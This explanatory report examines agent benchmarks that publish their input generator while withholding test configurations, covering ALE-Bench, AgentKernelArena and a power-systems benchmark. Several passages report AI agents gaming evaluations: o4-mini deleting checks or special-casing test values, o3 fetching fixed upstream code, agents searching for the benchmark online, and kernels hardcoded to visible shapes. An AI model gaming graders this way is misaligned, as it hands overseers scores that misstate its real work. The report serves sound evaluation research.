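# Agent benchmarks that publish their test generator and keep the test configurations private

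## What is published, what is withheld, and why

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can work on a task over many steps. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for agents with a fixed scoring method. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Benchmarks as Software* that benchmark scores shape product claims and investment. But a score means little if the model was trained on the answers. Developers train language models on text and code collected in bulk from the web, so anything a benchmark's designers put online may end up in the next model's training data.

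Keeping the whole test secret would prevent that, but then nobody outside could check it. As a compromise, some designers publish the generator, the script that produces the test inputs, but withhold the inputs they use to score solutions. Some programming contests work the same way.

### One task from prompt to score

The problem comes from AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) packages it for AI agents along with 39 others. The prompt describes a square delivery area with coordinates from 0 to 800 and an office at the centre, (400, 400). There are 1,000 orders, each with a restaurant and a destination. The agent must write a program that picks exactly 50 of them and prints a route for one courier. The route starts and ends at the office and visits each chosen restaurant before the matching customer. The courier can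 carry any number of meals at once. Moving between two points takes time equal to the horizontal plus the vertical distance, and T is the total time for the route. The program has two seconds of processor time per input.

For each input, the program earns 100,000,000 / (1000 + T) points, rounded to a whole number. A route with T = 5,000 earns 16,667 points, and one with T = 4,000 earns 20,000. The final score is the sum over 100 test cases, but a single invalid route makes the final score zero.

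A harness is the software that gives a model tools, runs it on tasks and records what it does. Here it gives the agent the problem and starts a four-hour clock. The agent writes a program, runs it on 50 visible cases and revises it based on the scores. It can also make more practice cases, because the problem statement explains how they are generated. The generator picks the four coordinates of each order at random from the whole numbers 0 to 800, and picks again until the restaurant and the destination are at least 100 apart. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so the same seed always produces the same 1,000 orders. When the agent is satisfied, it submits once. The harness then runs the program on the private cases and works out where its total score would have placed among the human contestants.

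Suppose the agent had computed excellent routes for the 50 visible cases and stored them in its program. The program would do very well on those cases but score zero on a fresh set of orders, because the stored routes would lead to the wrong addresses. A program that searches for a good route through any 1,000 orders would keep its score. The inputs that decide the score are called test configurations, and everything that one generator can produce is called a task family. The designers want to measure performance on the whole family, and the hidden configurations are a sample from it.

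### The parts that can be public or private

Buchanan and colleagues describe a task in Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of command-line work, as a timed exam with five components: the instruction, the environment (a packaged computer system with software and files), a known-correct solution, grading code that runs after the agent stops, and limits on time, memory and processors. A benchmark with generated inputs adds a generator, seeds and test configurations, and every attempt produces a log. Designers can publish or withhold nearly any of these independently of the others.

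The agent has to see the task text and the starting code, so a designer can keep them from the public but not from a company that runs the model on its own computers.

A reference solution is a working answer that the designer keeps on file. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the company's engineers, advises writing one for every task to prove that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts a correct answer. *FACET* (2026), a method for building terminal tasks automatically, adds a stricter check, in which the grader must return 0 in a clean environment without the solution and then 1 in another clean environment with it. Outsiders need the solution to repeat the second run, but publishing it gives the answer away. The courier problem avoids this conflict because nobody can compute the shortest route, so the scorer instead checks that a route is valid and measures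 its length.

Grading code also needs outside review because it can contain faults. In one Terminal-Bench task, it required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, but that requirement wasn't in the instruction. Anyone who can read the grading code can find such a fault, but they can also write code that does nothing except pass the grader.

Anyone with the generator and the seed can reproduce the test configurations, so a designer who publishes the generator must withhold the seed. If a person chose the generator's inputs by hand, there is no seed, and the designer must withhold the inputs instead.

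When deciding what to publish, designers most easily overlook the logs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) released the logs of all 21,730 agent runs in its study, about 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. A review of some of these logs found agents that had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, instead of solving the task, which scores alone would not have revealed. Publishing a log does not expose the hidden test configurations if the agent never saw them, which is the case when grading starts only after the agent has stopped. However, the log still contains the agent's solution, which can be used to train later models.

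### Four release policies

For the test material itself, designers have four main options.

| Policy | What an outsider can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Everything public | Rerun any evaluation, read the grader, find and repair faulty tasks | Assurance that a model did not train on the answers |
| Everything private | Read the reported score | Repeating the score, or telling a hard task from a broken one |
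| Generator public, inputs private | Draw fresh inputs, study what the test covers, run a parallel evaluation | Repeating the exact score, or inspecting the inputs behind it |
| Inputs public, generator private | Repeat the evaluation on the same inputs and inspect each one | Drawing replacements after the inputs leak, or checking how the designers chose them |

Publishing a benchmark in full lets outside users find defects that its developers missed. Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, automated auditing and deliberate attempts to exploit it before release, but Buchanan and colleagues still found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Outside users had already flagged about half of those. Fixing the defects moved some agents by up to three places on the leaderboard. Under a fully private policy, the same defects would have affected the scores, and nobody outside could have noticed them.

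Benchmarks commonly mix public and private tasks. In November 2025, CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, described its own version of CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can exploit known software vulnerabilities. CAISI's version combines some of the public tasks with private additions. Outsiders can study the public tasks and infer what the private ones are like, but they cannot check.

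If a benchmark publishes its test inputs without the generator, outsiders cannot produce more once those inputs are in the training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) calls this an "artifact only" release and does not count it as making the test renewable. Outsiders who have the generator can always draw another set, which is why the paper holds that a published procedure stays useful longer than published items. However, they cannot be certain of the official score while the official configurations are private. Someone who draws 100 new courier cases and reruns an agent's program gets only an estimate of that score, and cannot tell from the generator alone whether the operator's hidden cases came from it.

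### Five routes for contamination

Angulo and colleagues define contamination as information correlated with the answer reaching the system by a route other than the ability the score is meant to measure. They distinguish five routes, one of which is a leak during the evaluation. The other four are leaks in training, which can reveal the test item, the evidence behind it, an event that later settled it, or the general pattern it comes from. The coding cases below are illustrations, except where a source reports an actual event.

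*Direct* contamination, the familiar kind, occurs when a web crawler copies the task text, tests and reference solution from a benchmark's repository and the next model trains on the copy. Paraphrased and translated copies also count, and the usual filters miss them because they search for matching strings. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model performed at the level of GPT-4 after training on reworded test items.

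In *derivative* contamination, the exposure comes from the public material a benchmark was built from, even though the benchmark itself never leaks. Suppose a company builds a private set of repair tasks from old bugs in an open-source library. The bug reports have been on GitHub all along, and so has each gold patch, the human-written code change that serves as the reference solution. Angulo and colleagues call contamination direct if withholding the benchmark would have prevented the exposure, and derivative if, as in this example, it would not have.

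*Temporal* contamination occurs when a task's answer did not exist when the task was written but later enters training data. For example, an agent might have to find an undiscovered security flaw in a particular release of a web server. If the maintainers publish an advisory months later that names the faulty function, any model with later training data can recall the answer instead of working it out. Testing before the answer becomes public avoids the problem. *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming* (2024) used an AtCoder contest of 10 November 2024 to test a Gemini model that Google had released earlier, so the training data could not include anything about that contest.

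The *distributional* route is the hardest to classify. A developer could run the courier generator in bulk, collect programs that do well on its output, and train a model on them. No hidden test case has leaked, but the model may be reproducing a recipe when the score is meant to show that it can devise one. Whether this is contamination depends on the claim attached to the score. The score still supports the claim that the model writes good pickup-and-delivery programs, since the developer has simply trained it well for that task, but it no longer supports the claim that the model can reason through unfamiliar optimisation problems.

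*Acquired* contamination happens during the evaluation. CAISI found in its logs that OpenAI's o3, asked to fix a past bug in an open-source library, instead looked up the current version of the code, where the bug was already fixed. CAISI counted this in 2 of 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software issues. Agents had internet access so that they could install software packages. Angulo and colleagues distinguish three levels of acquired contamination: the answer is already in the agent's environment, for instance in the version history; the agent finds it on the web; or the agent breaks through the evaluation's isolation to reach it.

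The central claim is that keeping the test set private prevents direct contamination but no other kind. Part of this is true by definition, because contamination counts as direct if withholding the benchmark would have prevented it. The examples show that other kinds exist and that secrecy doesn't prevent them. The claim is a little too strong for acquired contamination, since an agent cannot download an answer key that nobody has posted. But the agent could still find the upstream bug fix, or a key that an operator left in the wrong folder.

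*DreamBench-SWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents carry information correctly from one session to the next. For part of the test, the right answer depends on random strings that are generated only after the public files are final and are never released, so memorising everything public does not help with those tasks. The document acknowledges that this method does not prove that the agent lacks network access, does not protect private files after someone discloses them, and fails if an operator accidentally places the answer files in the agent's environment.

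Generated inputs are less exposed than the general claim suggests. A random-number function produces the coordinates of a courier case, so they have no source documents, and no later event reveals them. This mostly closes the derivative and temporal routes for the configurations, though both remain open for the task text because people publicly discuss how to solve old contest problems. The distributional and acquired routes remain open for the configurations, and publishing the generator makes the distributional route easier to exploit because anyone can produce unlimited practice material.

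Angulo and colleagues nevertheless list a published generator among the remedies for distributional contamination. They reason that a tester can redraw the items and compare the scores. This exposes a model that has memorised particular instances, but not one that trained on the generator's output, which should do as well on the redrawn items as on the originals. To catch the second kind of model, the tester has to change the template while still testing the same skill, for example by limiting how many meals the courier can carry. Angulo and colleagues also include broader changes of this kind, such as renaming entities and adding irrelevant clauses, and for published generators these seem more useful than redrawing the items.

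### Two purposes of hiding inputs

Designers hide test inputs from the agent during the run so that it cannot tailor its solution to them, and from the public so that later models cannot train on them. A benchmark may need both. *AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) never shows the agent certain input configurations and also leaves them out of the public release, but it publishes the script that generates them.

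Tailoring means fitting code to a test the agent can see or guess. CAISI notes that other evaluators have reported models writing a test's specific values directly into their code. In its own logs, CAISI found five tasks out of 498 in which o4-mini, another OpenAI model, passed the tests with code that would clearly fail as a real repair, either by removing existing checks or by adding special logic for the test cases. CAISI uses the term "grader gaming" for solutions like these, which score well with the automatic grader without doing the intended task. Angulo and colleagues exclude grader gaming from their taxonomy. Fresh inputs reliably catch stored answers, but they are less reliable at catching a deleted check because the program may run correctly on new inputs without it.

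To prevent an agent from tailoring its solution to the test inputs, the operator needs to keep them secret only until the agent submits. The operator could publish them a minute later without invalidating the result. To prevent models from being trained on the inputs, the operator has to keep them secret for as long as anyone plans to score new models on them, which may be years. Terminal-Bench illustrates the difference. Its grading code runs only after the agent stops, but the code is in a public repository, where anyone can read it or collect it for training data.

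A company may also keep a task off the internet but leave the tests in the agent's working folder, where the agent can fit its code to them. If the model runs on another company's servers, the text of those tests goes there too. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by evaluating closed models through their web interfaces. This exposure is hard to avoid when a test is made of questions, since the model must read a question to answer it. In the courier problem, the hidden orders go to the submitted program, which runs on the operator's machine, and the model never receives them.

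## A benchmark that hides input shapes written by a language model

AgentKernelArena, which AMD published in May 2026, tests whether coding agents can make programs for graphics processors run faster. As in the courier problem, the agent submits code and the operator runs it on inputs the agent has never seen. A language model wrote these inputs, whereas a random-number function picks the courier's orders. AMD keeps the test inputs private and releases the script that prompted the model to write them. Anyone can run the script, but they are unlikely to get the same inputs.

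### Kernels and input shapes

A graphics processor, or GPU, carries out thousands of calculations at once. *Kernel Foundry* (2026) defines a GPU kernel as a function that runs in parallel across many GPU threads. A kernel's input shape is the list of sizes of the arrays it receives. In one AgentKernelArena task, the kernel rescales each row of a table of numbers. Younesian and colleagues test it on five visible shapes, from 32 rows by 128 columns to 512 by 4,096.

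Input shapes change constantly in real use. When a language model answers a request, the model's design fixes one side of a matrix multiplication, and the number of tokens in the request determines the other, according to Databricks' *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*. Programmers make a kernel faster by fitting it to a particular shape, for instance by choosing how many rows each group of threads handles or how much fast on-chip memory to reserve. Databricks does this on purpose for shapes that occur in its own systems, but it is a fault in a kernel that is supposed to be general. If a kernel reserves memory for only 32 rows because no test had more, it will fail on 64, and those tests will not detect the failure.

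### The tasks and the visible score

AgentKernelArena has 196 tasks in three categories. In the 24 HIP-to-HIP tasks, the agent receives a working kernel in HIP, AMD's C++-like language for GPU code, and has to make it faster. In the 148 Triton-to-Triton tasks, it has to do the same for a kernel in Triton, a Python-based language. In the 24 PyTorch-to-HIP tasks, the agent receives an operation written in PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks, and has to write the HIP kernel from scratch. The two HIP categories cover the same 24 operations, so comparing them shows how starting from existing code affects the results.

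The agent has an hour per task and full use of a command line. It can compile, test and time its kernel on the visible shapes any number of times, and the prompt asks for up to three successive versions. When the session ends, the harness repeats the measurements. A kernel that compiles earns 20 points. If its output also matches the reference on every visible shape, within a small tolerance, it earns another 100. Only a kernel that passes both checks earns points for speed, equal to 100 times the original running time divided by the new one. A correct kernel that runs 1.5 times as fast as the original therefore scores 270.

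The speed term has no upper limit, so an agent judged only on the visible score has an incentive to fit its kernel tightly to the visible shapes.

In April 2026, Younesian and colleagues tested eight pairings of an agent and a model on AMD's MI300X GPU, running each pairing three times. Five pairings used Cursor Agent, two used Anthropic's Claude Code and one used OpenAI's Codex.

### The hidden test, step by step

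The hidden shapes came from a separate pass over the benchmark. For each task, Younesian and colleagues had Cursor Agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, read the kernel and its existing tests and write eight new configurations. That makes 1,568 for the whole benchmark. The configurations had to differ in structure and span six categories:

- edge cases, such as a batch of one or a dimension exactly equal to the kernel's block size
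- larger inputs, with the main dimension at least two to four times as big
- smaller inputs, reduced by similar factors
- sizes that align badly with the hardware, such as the primes 37, 131 and 4003
- lopsided inputs, such as 1 by 65,536
- realistic inputs, with shapes from actual transformer workloads

After an agent finishes, the evaluation script makes two copies of the task folder, one with the original code and one with the agent's kernel, and writes the same hidden shapes into both. According to AMD's *Evaluate kernels on held-out shapes* (2026), part of the July documentation, the shapes replace a list called TEST_SHAPES in the test script for tasks taken from vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. In the HIP and PyTorch tasks, they go into the function that creates the inputs. Both copies are then compiled, checked for correctness and timed.

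Running the original as well matters because some hidden shapes may exceed what it was ever designed to handle. It would be unfair to blame the agent for those. Each task therefore has one of four outcomes:

| Original code | Agent's kernel | AMD's label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | both_pass | The optimisation carried over |
| Passes | Fails | opt_regression | The agent's version lost generality |
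| Fails | Fails | both_fail | The shapes were probably outside the design |
| Fails | Passes | opt_improvement | The agent's version is more robust |

Conditional correctness is the pass rate of the agent's kernels on the tasks where the original passes. If the original passes on 20 of 24 tasks and the agent's kernels pass on 15 of those 20, conditional correctness is 15/20, or 75%. The other four tasks are excluded, even if the agent's kernels pass on them.

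For the tasks in the both_pass group, Younesian and colleagues also compute a generalization gap:

$$\Delta_g = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{seen}} - \bar{s}_{\text{unseen}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{seen}}}$$

The gap is the drop in mean speedup from visible to hidden shapes, divided by the mean speedup on visible shapes. If the 15 surviving kernels average 6 times the speed of the originals on visible shapes and 4.5 times on hidden ones, the gap is (6 − 4.5)/6 = 0.25, a loss of a quarter of the speedup. If they averaged 7.5 times on hidden shapes, the gap would be −0.25. The calculation excludes kernels that crash on hidden shapes, so the gap can be small even when many kernels fail.

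### Results by category

| Category | Tasks | Best mean speedup, visible shapes | Conditional correctness across the eight pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIP-to-HIP | 24 | 6.69× | 93.6% to 100% |
| Triton-to-Triton | 148 | 2.13× | 90.9% to 99.4% |
| PyTorch-to-HIP | 24 | 6.89× | 59.7% to 90.3% |

Kernels written from scratch did clearly worse than edited ones. Younesian and colleagues say this is because agents writing from scratch hardcode buffer sizes and loop limits to fit the shapes they can see, while agents editing a working kernel start with code that already handles other sizes. The error messages support this explanation. For example, Cursor Agent with Opus 4.7 wrote a kernel for a feed-forward layer that ran 9.6 times as fast as the original on the visible shapes. The kernel fixed the maximum number of rows at 32, so it stopped with an error on a hidden shape with 64.

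Starting from working code does not always prevent the fault. In a HIP-to-HIP task, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 reached a 28.9-fold speedup with a kernel that allowed at most 32 channels, but a hidden shape had 37. Triton kernels failed less often and for other reasons. One used a function that accepts only powers of two, which happened to fit every visible shape. Another ran without an error message but returned numbers off by as much as 4.70.

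The kernels that still worked on the hidden shapes mostly kept their speed. For Triton, the gap stayed within 0.1 in either direction for every pairing. In HIP-to-HIP, several pairings did better on the hidden shapes, and Cursor Agent with Opus 4.7 gained 23%. Younesian and colleagues suggest that the hidden shapes sometimes expose parallelism the kernel could already exploit. The mix of sizes may also explain the gains, though this is an inference. In one Triton task they detail, the speedup grew with the size of the matrices. If that is common, a hidden set with more large shapes will produce higher speedups from the same kernels, and a negative gap will reflect the mix of sizes more than the kernels' generality.

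The lowest figure, 59.7%, also needs correcting. It evidently belongs to Cursor Agent with GPT-5.4, which failed 8 to 11 of the 24 PyTorch-to-HIP tasks per run on the hidden shapes. But for about 7 of the 24 tasks in each run, it produced no kernel that compiled, typically because the code connecting the kernel to Python was missing or malformed, and those tasks would fail on any shape. Conditional correctness requires only that the original passes, and the published percentages match a count over all 24 tasks, so the broken kernels seem to be included. If they are, the hidden shapes broke only one to four of the roughly 17 kernels per run that had previously worked.

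This too is an inference from counts in the paper's appendix. The finding still holds, since most other pairings compiled at least 95% of their kernels and still had fewer correct on hidden shapes than on visible ones. But it suggests that the "up to 40%" drop in correctness in Younesian and colleagues' conclusion overstates hardcoding. Counting only the kernels that passed the visible shapes would give a better measure.

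The highest score is also uncertain. The main text gives a maximum of 90.3%, for Codex, but the appendix lists 92% for Cursor Agent with Opus 4.6. Over three runs of 24 tasks, 65 successes out of 72 is 90.3% and 66 is 91.7%. The two scores may therefore differ by only one success, but that difference determines which agent ranks first.

### An earlier benchmark with printed shapes

Researchers at Sakana AI had found kernels fitted to their test shapes a year earlier. Their paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun et al., 2025), began with KernelBench, a public set of 250 tasks that checks each kernel on one input configuration. Their system averaged a 3.13-fold speedup on 200 of these tasks, but only 1.49-fold after they removed badly designed ones. One of the removed tasks applied softmax, which turns numbers into proportions, to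 a single value. The answer is always 1, and a kernel that hardcoded it ran more than 120 times as fast as the reference.

They then built robust-kbench, which checks correctness under several input sizes and initial settings. Their system optimised each kernel's running time on one input shape, and they timed the resulting kernels on others. Kernels for layer normalisation and a small linear layer lost speed on the new shapes, but a kernel for a block of ResNet, an image-recognition network, kept its advantage. These three tasks are better evidence that overfitting happens than of how often it happens. The results also concern speed, whereas the most serious failures in AgentKernelArena were crashes and wrong output.

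Robust-kbench follows the fully public policy, so it publishes the kind of input shapes that AMD hides. For example, the settings for one linear-layer task list batch sizes of 64 and 4.

### Model-driven and deterministic generators

Younesian and colleagues release the generation script "so that the protocol is fully reproducible and extensible". This is a fair description of the protocol, since an outsider can read the instructions, run them on the same public tasks and put the resulting shapes through the same evaluator. However, the outsider cannot recover the reported hidden-shape scores, partly because the shape file is secret.

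A deterministic generator, such as the courier problem's, can recreate its inputs from the seed. AgentKernelArena's script starts a coding agent, shows it a kernel and asks it for shapes, so the result depends on how the model samples its output. The command AMD documents takes a task folder, an output folder, a choice of agent and a time limit, but no seed. If AMD lost the file of hidden shapes, running the script again would almost certainly not restore it.

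The evidence that shapes would differ between runs is indirect, because Younesian and colleagues describe only one generation pass. They left temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, at each platform's default. According to *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), most providers' default is 1.0, which leaves plenty of randomness. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) points out that even at a temperature of zero, the timing of parallel operations on the GPU can change the output. That study had GPT-5 write test cases for the same 43 requirements three times. For 33 of the requirements, the number of valid tests was the same each time, though the tests could still differ in content. The overall success rate stayed close to 96% in all three runs.

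Pass rates in AgentKernelArena might similarly change little from one draw of hidden shapes to the next, though this extrapolates from a different task. The kernel limited to 32 channels fails if any hidden shape has more, and a script that requires larger inputs will usually supply one. But with only 24 tasks in a category, each changed outcome shifts the pass rate by about four percentage points, enough to reorder agents with close scores. Speedups should vary more than pass rates because they depend on the exact sizes.

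Younesian and colleagues warn that providers update a model's weights without changing its name, so the same script may later draw from a different distribution.

Even the visible scores are hard to repeat exactly. In a July 2026 post, Younesian and colleagues write that anyone with the same settings and hardware can reproduce them, but they also warn that commercial agents change their tools and default models between releases. The benchmark has changed too. AMD's *AgentKernelArena release notes* (2026) for version 0.2.0 describe a new timing method, a correction to a GELU task whose code had been computing ReLU instead, and fixes to two operations, InnerProd and MaskedLanguageModel, that had been inaccurate on large shapes. All three names appear in the May task list. If these are the same tasks, which seems likely, the current version cannot reproduce the May results for them, and the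 inaccuracy on large shapes could have affected the hidden test in particular.

A deterministic generator has the advantage that anyone can replay a failure, because the inputs come from fixed rules. In a contest in the summer of 2026, GPU MODE, a community of GPU programmers, asked for fast kernels for QR factorisation, a standard way of splitting a matrix into two simpler ones, and published its seeded generator. Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, used it to run 1,050 test cases on the five highest-ranked entries. These entries had passed every check in the contest, but each failed between 3 and 357 of the 1,050 cases. The contest's baseline passed them all.

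The fixed rules also let contestants tailor their kernels to the generator. Four of the five kernels contained dedicated code for the kinds of matrix it builds. One of them checked four matrices in a batch, and if they matched the generator's pattern for nearly redundant matrices, it processed only 768 of the 1,024 columns. A model-driven generator has no such fixed pattern for a kernel to detect, although a model asked for awkward sizes may well choose some more often than others. It can also read an unfamiliar kernel and choose shapes to suit it, such as a dimension equal to that kernel's block size. With a deterministic generator, somebody would have to write sensible rules for each of the 196 tasks.

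### The released module

By July 2026, AMD had made the hidden test an optional module that the user starts by hand after a run. The normal commands skip it, so an ordinary AgentKernelArena score doesn't include results on hidden shapes. The module stores new shapes in a folder that the project's version control ignores, which keeps users from publishing them by accident. It reports conditional correctness and the share of the speedup that remains on the hidden shapes. It supports the same task groups as in the May paper, although the benchmark has since grown to 397 task packages.

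In this setup, each user has a private test set, which is useful for a company checking its own kernels. But if two laboratories each report 85% conditional correctness, they have measured it on different shapes, possibly written by different models, since the module accepts Claude Code, Codex or Cursor as the author. Their figures are comparable only if they exchange files, and then the shapes are no longer private to either laboratory. This follows from the documented workflow, though AMD does not discuss it.

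### The test author among the test takers

Cursor Agent with the model identifier claude-4.6-opus-high wrote the hidden shapes. The same agent with the same identifier is one of the eight pairings in Younesian and colleagues' table of tested agents, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 is another. Their appendix nevertheless describes the setup that wrote the shapes as "distinct from the agents evaluated in the main results", which is true only in the sense that the shapes came from separate sessions.

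It is unknown whether the overlap affected the scores. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) describes the worry that a test set generated by a model may systematically favour that model, and *Silencer* (2025) reports experiments in which models showed such a bias. In such tests, a model may also supply the answer key or grade the answers. Here the reference code decides whether an output is correct, which removes the most obvious way for a model to favour itself. The tests could still favour Opus 4.6 in a subtler way, though this is an inference. If the model overlooks a certain kind of input when writing a kernel, it may overlook the same kind when writing the tests.

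The results give no clear sign of this. If the appendix is right, Cursor Agent with Opus 4.6 came first in PyTorch-to-HIP, narrowly ahead of Codex with an OpenAI model. Opus 4.7 led in HIP-to-HIP, and GPT-5.3-Codex led in Triton. A small advantage could easily go unnoticed among differences of this size. The July module would allow a proper check, in which models from several companies each write a set of shapes and every agent runs on all of them.

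Opus 4.6, which wrote the hidden shapes, is a commercial model that runs on company servers, so the shapes have presumably passed through systems outside AMD's control. Whether a provider could train on them depends on its data terms, which Younesian and colleagues do not describe.

### What is already public

The paper prints the six categories and several example sizes, including 37, 131 and 4003. The channel error quoted in the appendix shows that a hidden shape for that task had 37 channels, so the secret file contains at least one of the printed sizes.

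Disclosing a hidden test configuration can change the code that models write. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three models optimise kernels for Apple GPUs over repeated rounds of feedback, then tested each final kernel on one hidden configuration. Of 53 speedups, 16 did not carry over. Three of the task descriptions had named the hidden configuration by mistake, and some models wrote special code for it. Gallego reran those three tasks with and without the disclosure, and all four special cases that had depended on it disappeared when it was removed. The overall pass rate barely changed, but one kernel's result on the hidden configuration fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times the original speed.

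AMD's leak is less serious than Gallego's, whose models had the hidden setting in their prompts, while an agent in AgentKernelArena would have to know the paper from training or look it up. The categories are also hard to exploit, because a kernel that handles primes, single rows and very large inputs is a general kernel, which is what the benchmark is meant to reward. The specific numbers are easier to exploit, since code can test for 37 as easily as for 32. Gallego found that sizes that are not powers of two, such as 192 and 1536, still caught kernels that had special code for the expected sizes. AMD's primes follow the same principle, but they would work better if they had not been published.

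The kernels come from public code. Younesian and colleagues took 118 from vLLM, 30 from a public AMD benchmark and the specifications for the other two categories from a GPU MODE dataset. Faster versions of the same kernels may already be online, and a model that has memorised one can submit it as its own optimisation. Hidden shapes do not guard against this derivative contamination, because a well-written kernel passes on new shapes whether the agent devised it or recalled it. It is unknown how often this happened in the April runs.

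A developer could also train a model on all the public tasks, using fresh shapes from the released script. AMD's *What is AgentKernelArena?* (2026) offers the compilation, correctness and speed results as rewards for reinforcement learning, a training method that makes a model's better-scoring outputs more likely. AMD would have to hide some of the tasks, as well as the shapes, to find out whether a model trained this way had learned to optimise kernels in general or only the ones in the benchmark.

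## Benchmarks that keep only a random seed secret

AMD has to keep a file of hidden shapes secret, but the operator of a deterministic generator can delete the hidden inputs and store only the seed. Two benchmarks from 2026 work this way, one on electric power engineering and the other on how well agents work in teams.

### From a public case to a hidden one

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) presents 41 task families on subjects such as short circuits, microgrids and wind forecasting. The agent reads a task file and writes its answer in specified fields. A grading program, the evaluator, then recalculates the physics and gives a score from 0 to 1. An answer that breaks a hard limit, such as a generator's maximum output, is infeasible and scores 0. The agent can explain its reasoning, but the explanation doesn't affect the score.

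Each family has one public case. In the short-circuit family, the agent has to work out how much current flows when all three phases of a network short together. The public case has a voltage U of 10.5 kilovolts, a reference power S of 100 megavolt-amperes and a list of impedances, which limit the current. The largest possible current is

$$I_{\max} = \frac{c}{z} \cdot \frac{S}{\sqrt{3}\,U}$$

where z is the total impedance relative to the reference and c is a standard allowance for high voltage, here 1.1. If z were 0.5, the answer would be 12.1 kiloamperes. The evaluator accepts answers within 0.1% of the correct value.

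To make a hidden case, the generator takes the public case and a private seed and goes through these steps:

1. It redraws the numbers. Suppose the new impedances add up to 0.6.
2. The family's reference solver, a program that computes the best answer, solves the new case. Here it gets 10.1 kiloamperes.
3. The evaluator checks that this answer is feasible.
4. The generator changes the answer slightly and scores the altered versions. None of them may score higher than the original.
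5. If the case passes every check, the generator keeps it. Otherwise it redraws, following a fixed rule, so the same seed always leads to the same accepted case.

An agent that had memorised 12.1 would now be wrong by about 20%, while an agent that knew the formula would be right.

The fourth step matters most when a task has many acceptable answers. In the microgrid family, the agent schedules generators and a battery to meet demand. Any schedule within the limits is feasible, but only the cheapest scores 1, and the others lose points in proportion to their extra cost. If a small change makes the reference schedule cheaper, the reference was not the best answer, and scores based on it would be wrong. But trying small changes cannot find a cheaper schedule that uses the generators in a completely different way. Trashchenkov acknowledges that the reference is not proven to be the best answer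 in every family. If an agent beats the reference, the evaluator caps the score at 1, and the operator treats the result as a warning.

The agent has to read the hidden case, unlike in the courier problem, so any company that runs the model on its servers also receives the case. An agent's answer to a hidden case, or the evaluator's comments on that answer, could also reveal the solution, so Trashchenkov publishes only totals for the hidden cases. Once an operator discloses a round, the next round needs a new seed. A cautious operator would also change the seed after any round in which commercial models had read the cases, even if nobody had published them.

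### The trial draws

To test the generator, Trashchenkov drew eight variants of each family from a fixed seed, 328 in all. The generator found an acceptable case every time without running out of redraws. In 40 families, all eight variants were different. In the other family, the agent has to find the damaged section of a power line. The fault can be in only a few places, and the eight draws gave just four distinct cases. Anyone with the public generator could list most or all of the possible cases in that family and store the answers.

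Across the continuous quantities, the standard deviation averaged about a fifth of the mean. Trashchenkov concludes that the variants are "genuinely different problems". They differ enough that a memorized answer to one variant would fail on another, given the 0.1% tolerance. But every variant of the short-circuit task needs the same formula, so a system could still succeed by learning the task distribution. The trial draws therefore show only that the generator produces varied cases its own solver can solve.

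### Similar scores on public and hidden cases

In June 2026, Trashchenkov ran three agents on the 41 public cases and on one new hidden case per family. Each agent had one run per case, with a ten-minute limit.

| Agent and model | Public cases feasible | Public mean score | Hidden cases feasible | Hidden mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 40 of 41 | 0.973 | 41 of 41 | 0.995 |
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 40 of 41 | 0.973 | 41 of 41 | 1.000 |
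| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39 of 41 | 0.951 | 40 of 41 | 0.973 |

The models did slightly worse on the public cases than on the hidden ones, though they should have done better if they had memorised the public answers. Trashchenkov notes that this expected sign of contamination is missing, but argues for the generator on the grounds that future models may have trained on the public cases.

This caution is right, because contamination could be present without showing in these scores. The agents solved almost everything, so memorised answers could have added very little. The hidden cases may also have been easier, which would cancel out any advantage from memorised public answers. Cursor lost points on only two public tasks, scoring 0.9 on a screening task and 0 on a charging schedule for electric cars, and it got full marks on the hidden versions of both. All three agents failed the public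 charging schedule, but Codex and Cursor found feasible schedules for the hidden one. With one run per case, these differences could be luck. Comparing public and hidden scores also wouldn't reveal distributional contamination, which would raise both alike.

The scores also don't show that the generator protects against contamination. The benchmark was new, so the models had probably never trained on its public cases. If so, there was no contamination to protect against, and a second set of public cases would have given similar scores. Testing the protection would require a model known to have trained on the public answers, to see whether it scores lower on the hidden cases.

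Weaker models would have left room for a gap between public and private scores, but Trashchenkov's runs of four such models used only the public cases. Their mean scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 in OpenCode and from 0.44 to 0.85 in another harness, Aider.

### Three agents against the grader

In one hidden case from the damaged-section family, all three agents chose the same section, and the evaluator marked them all wrong. Their answer fitted the customers' complaints and the readings of the fault indicators, devices on the line that register when a fault current passes, while the evaluator's answer contradicted those readings. Trashchenkov investigated and found that the agents were right.

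The error was in how the evaluator predicted the readings. Imagine a line running from a substation through points A, B, C and D, with an indicator at each point. If the fault is between B and C, current flows from the substation through A and B into the fault and never reaches C. The indicators at A and B should register it, and the one at C should not. The evaluator counted one point too many and expected C to register as well. Given readings at A and B only, it would therefore place the fault between A and B. (The line is invented, but the error is the one Trashchenkov describes.)

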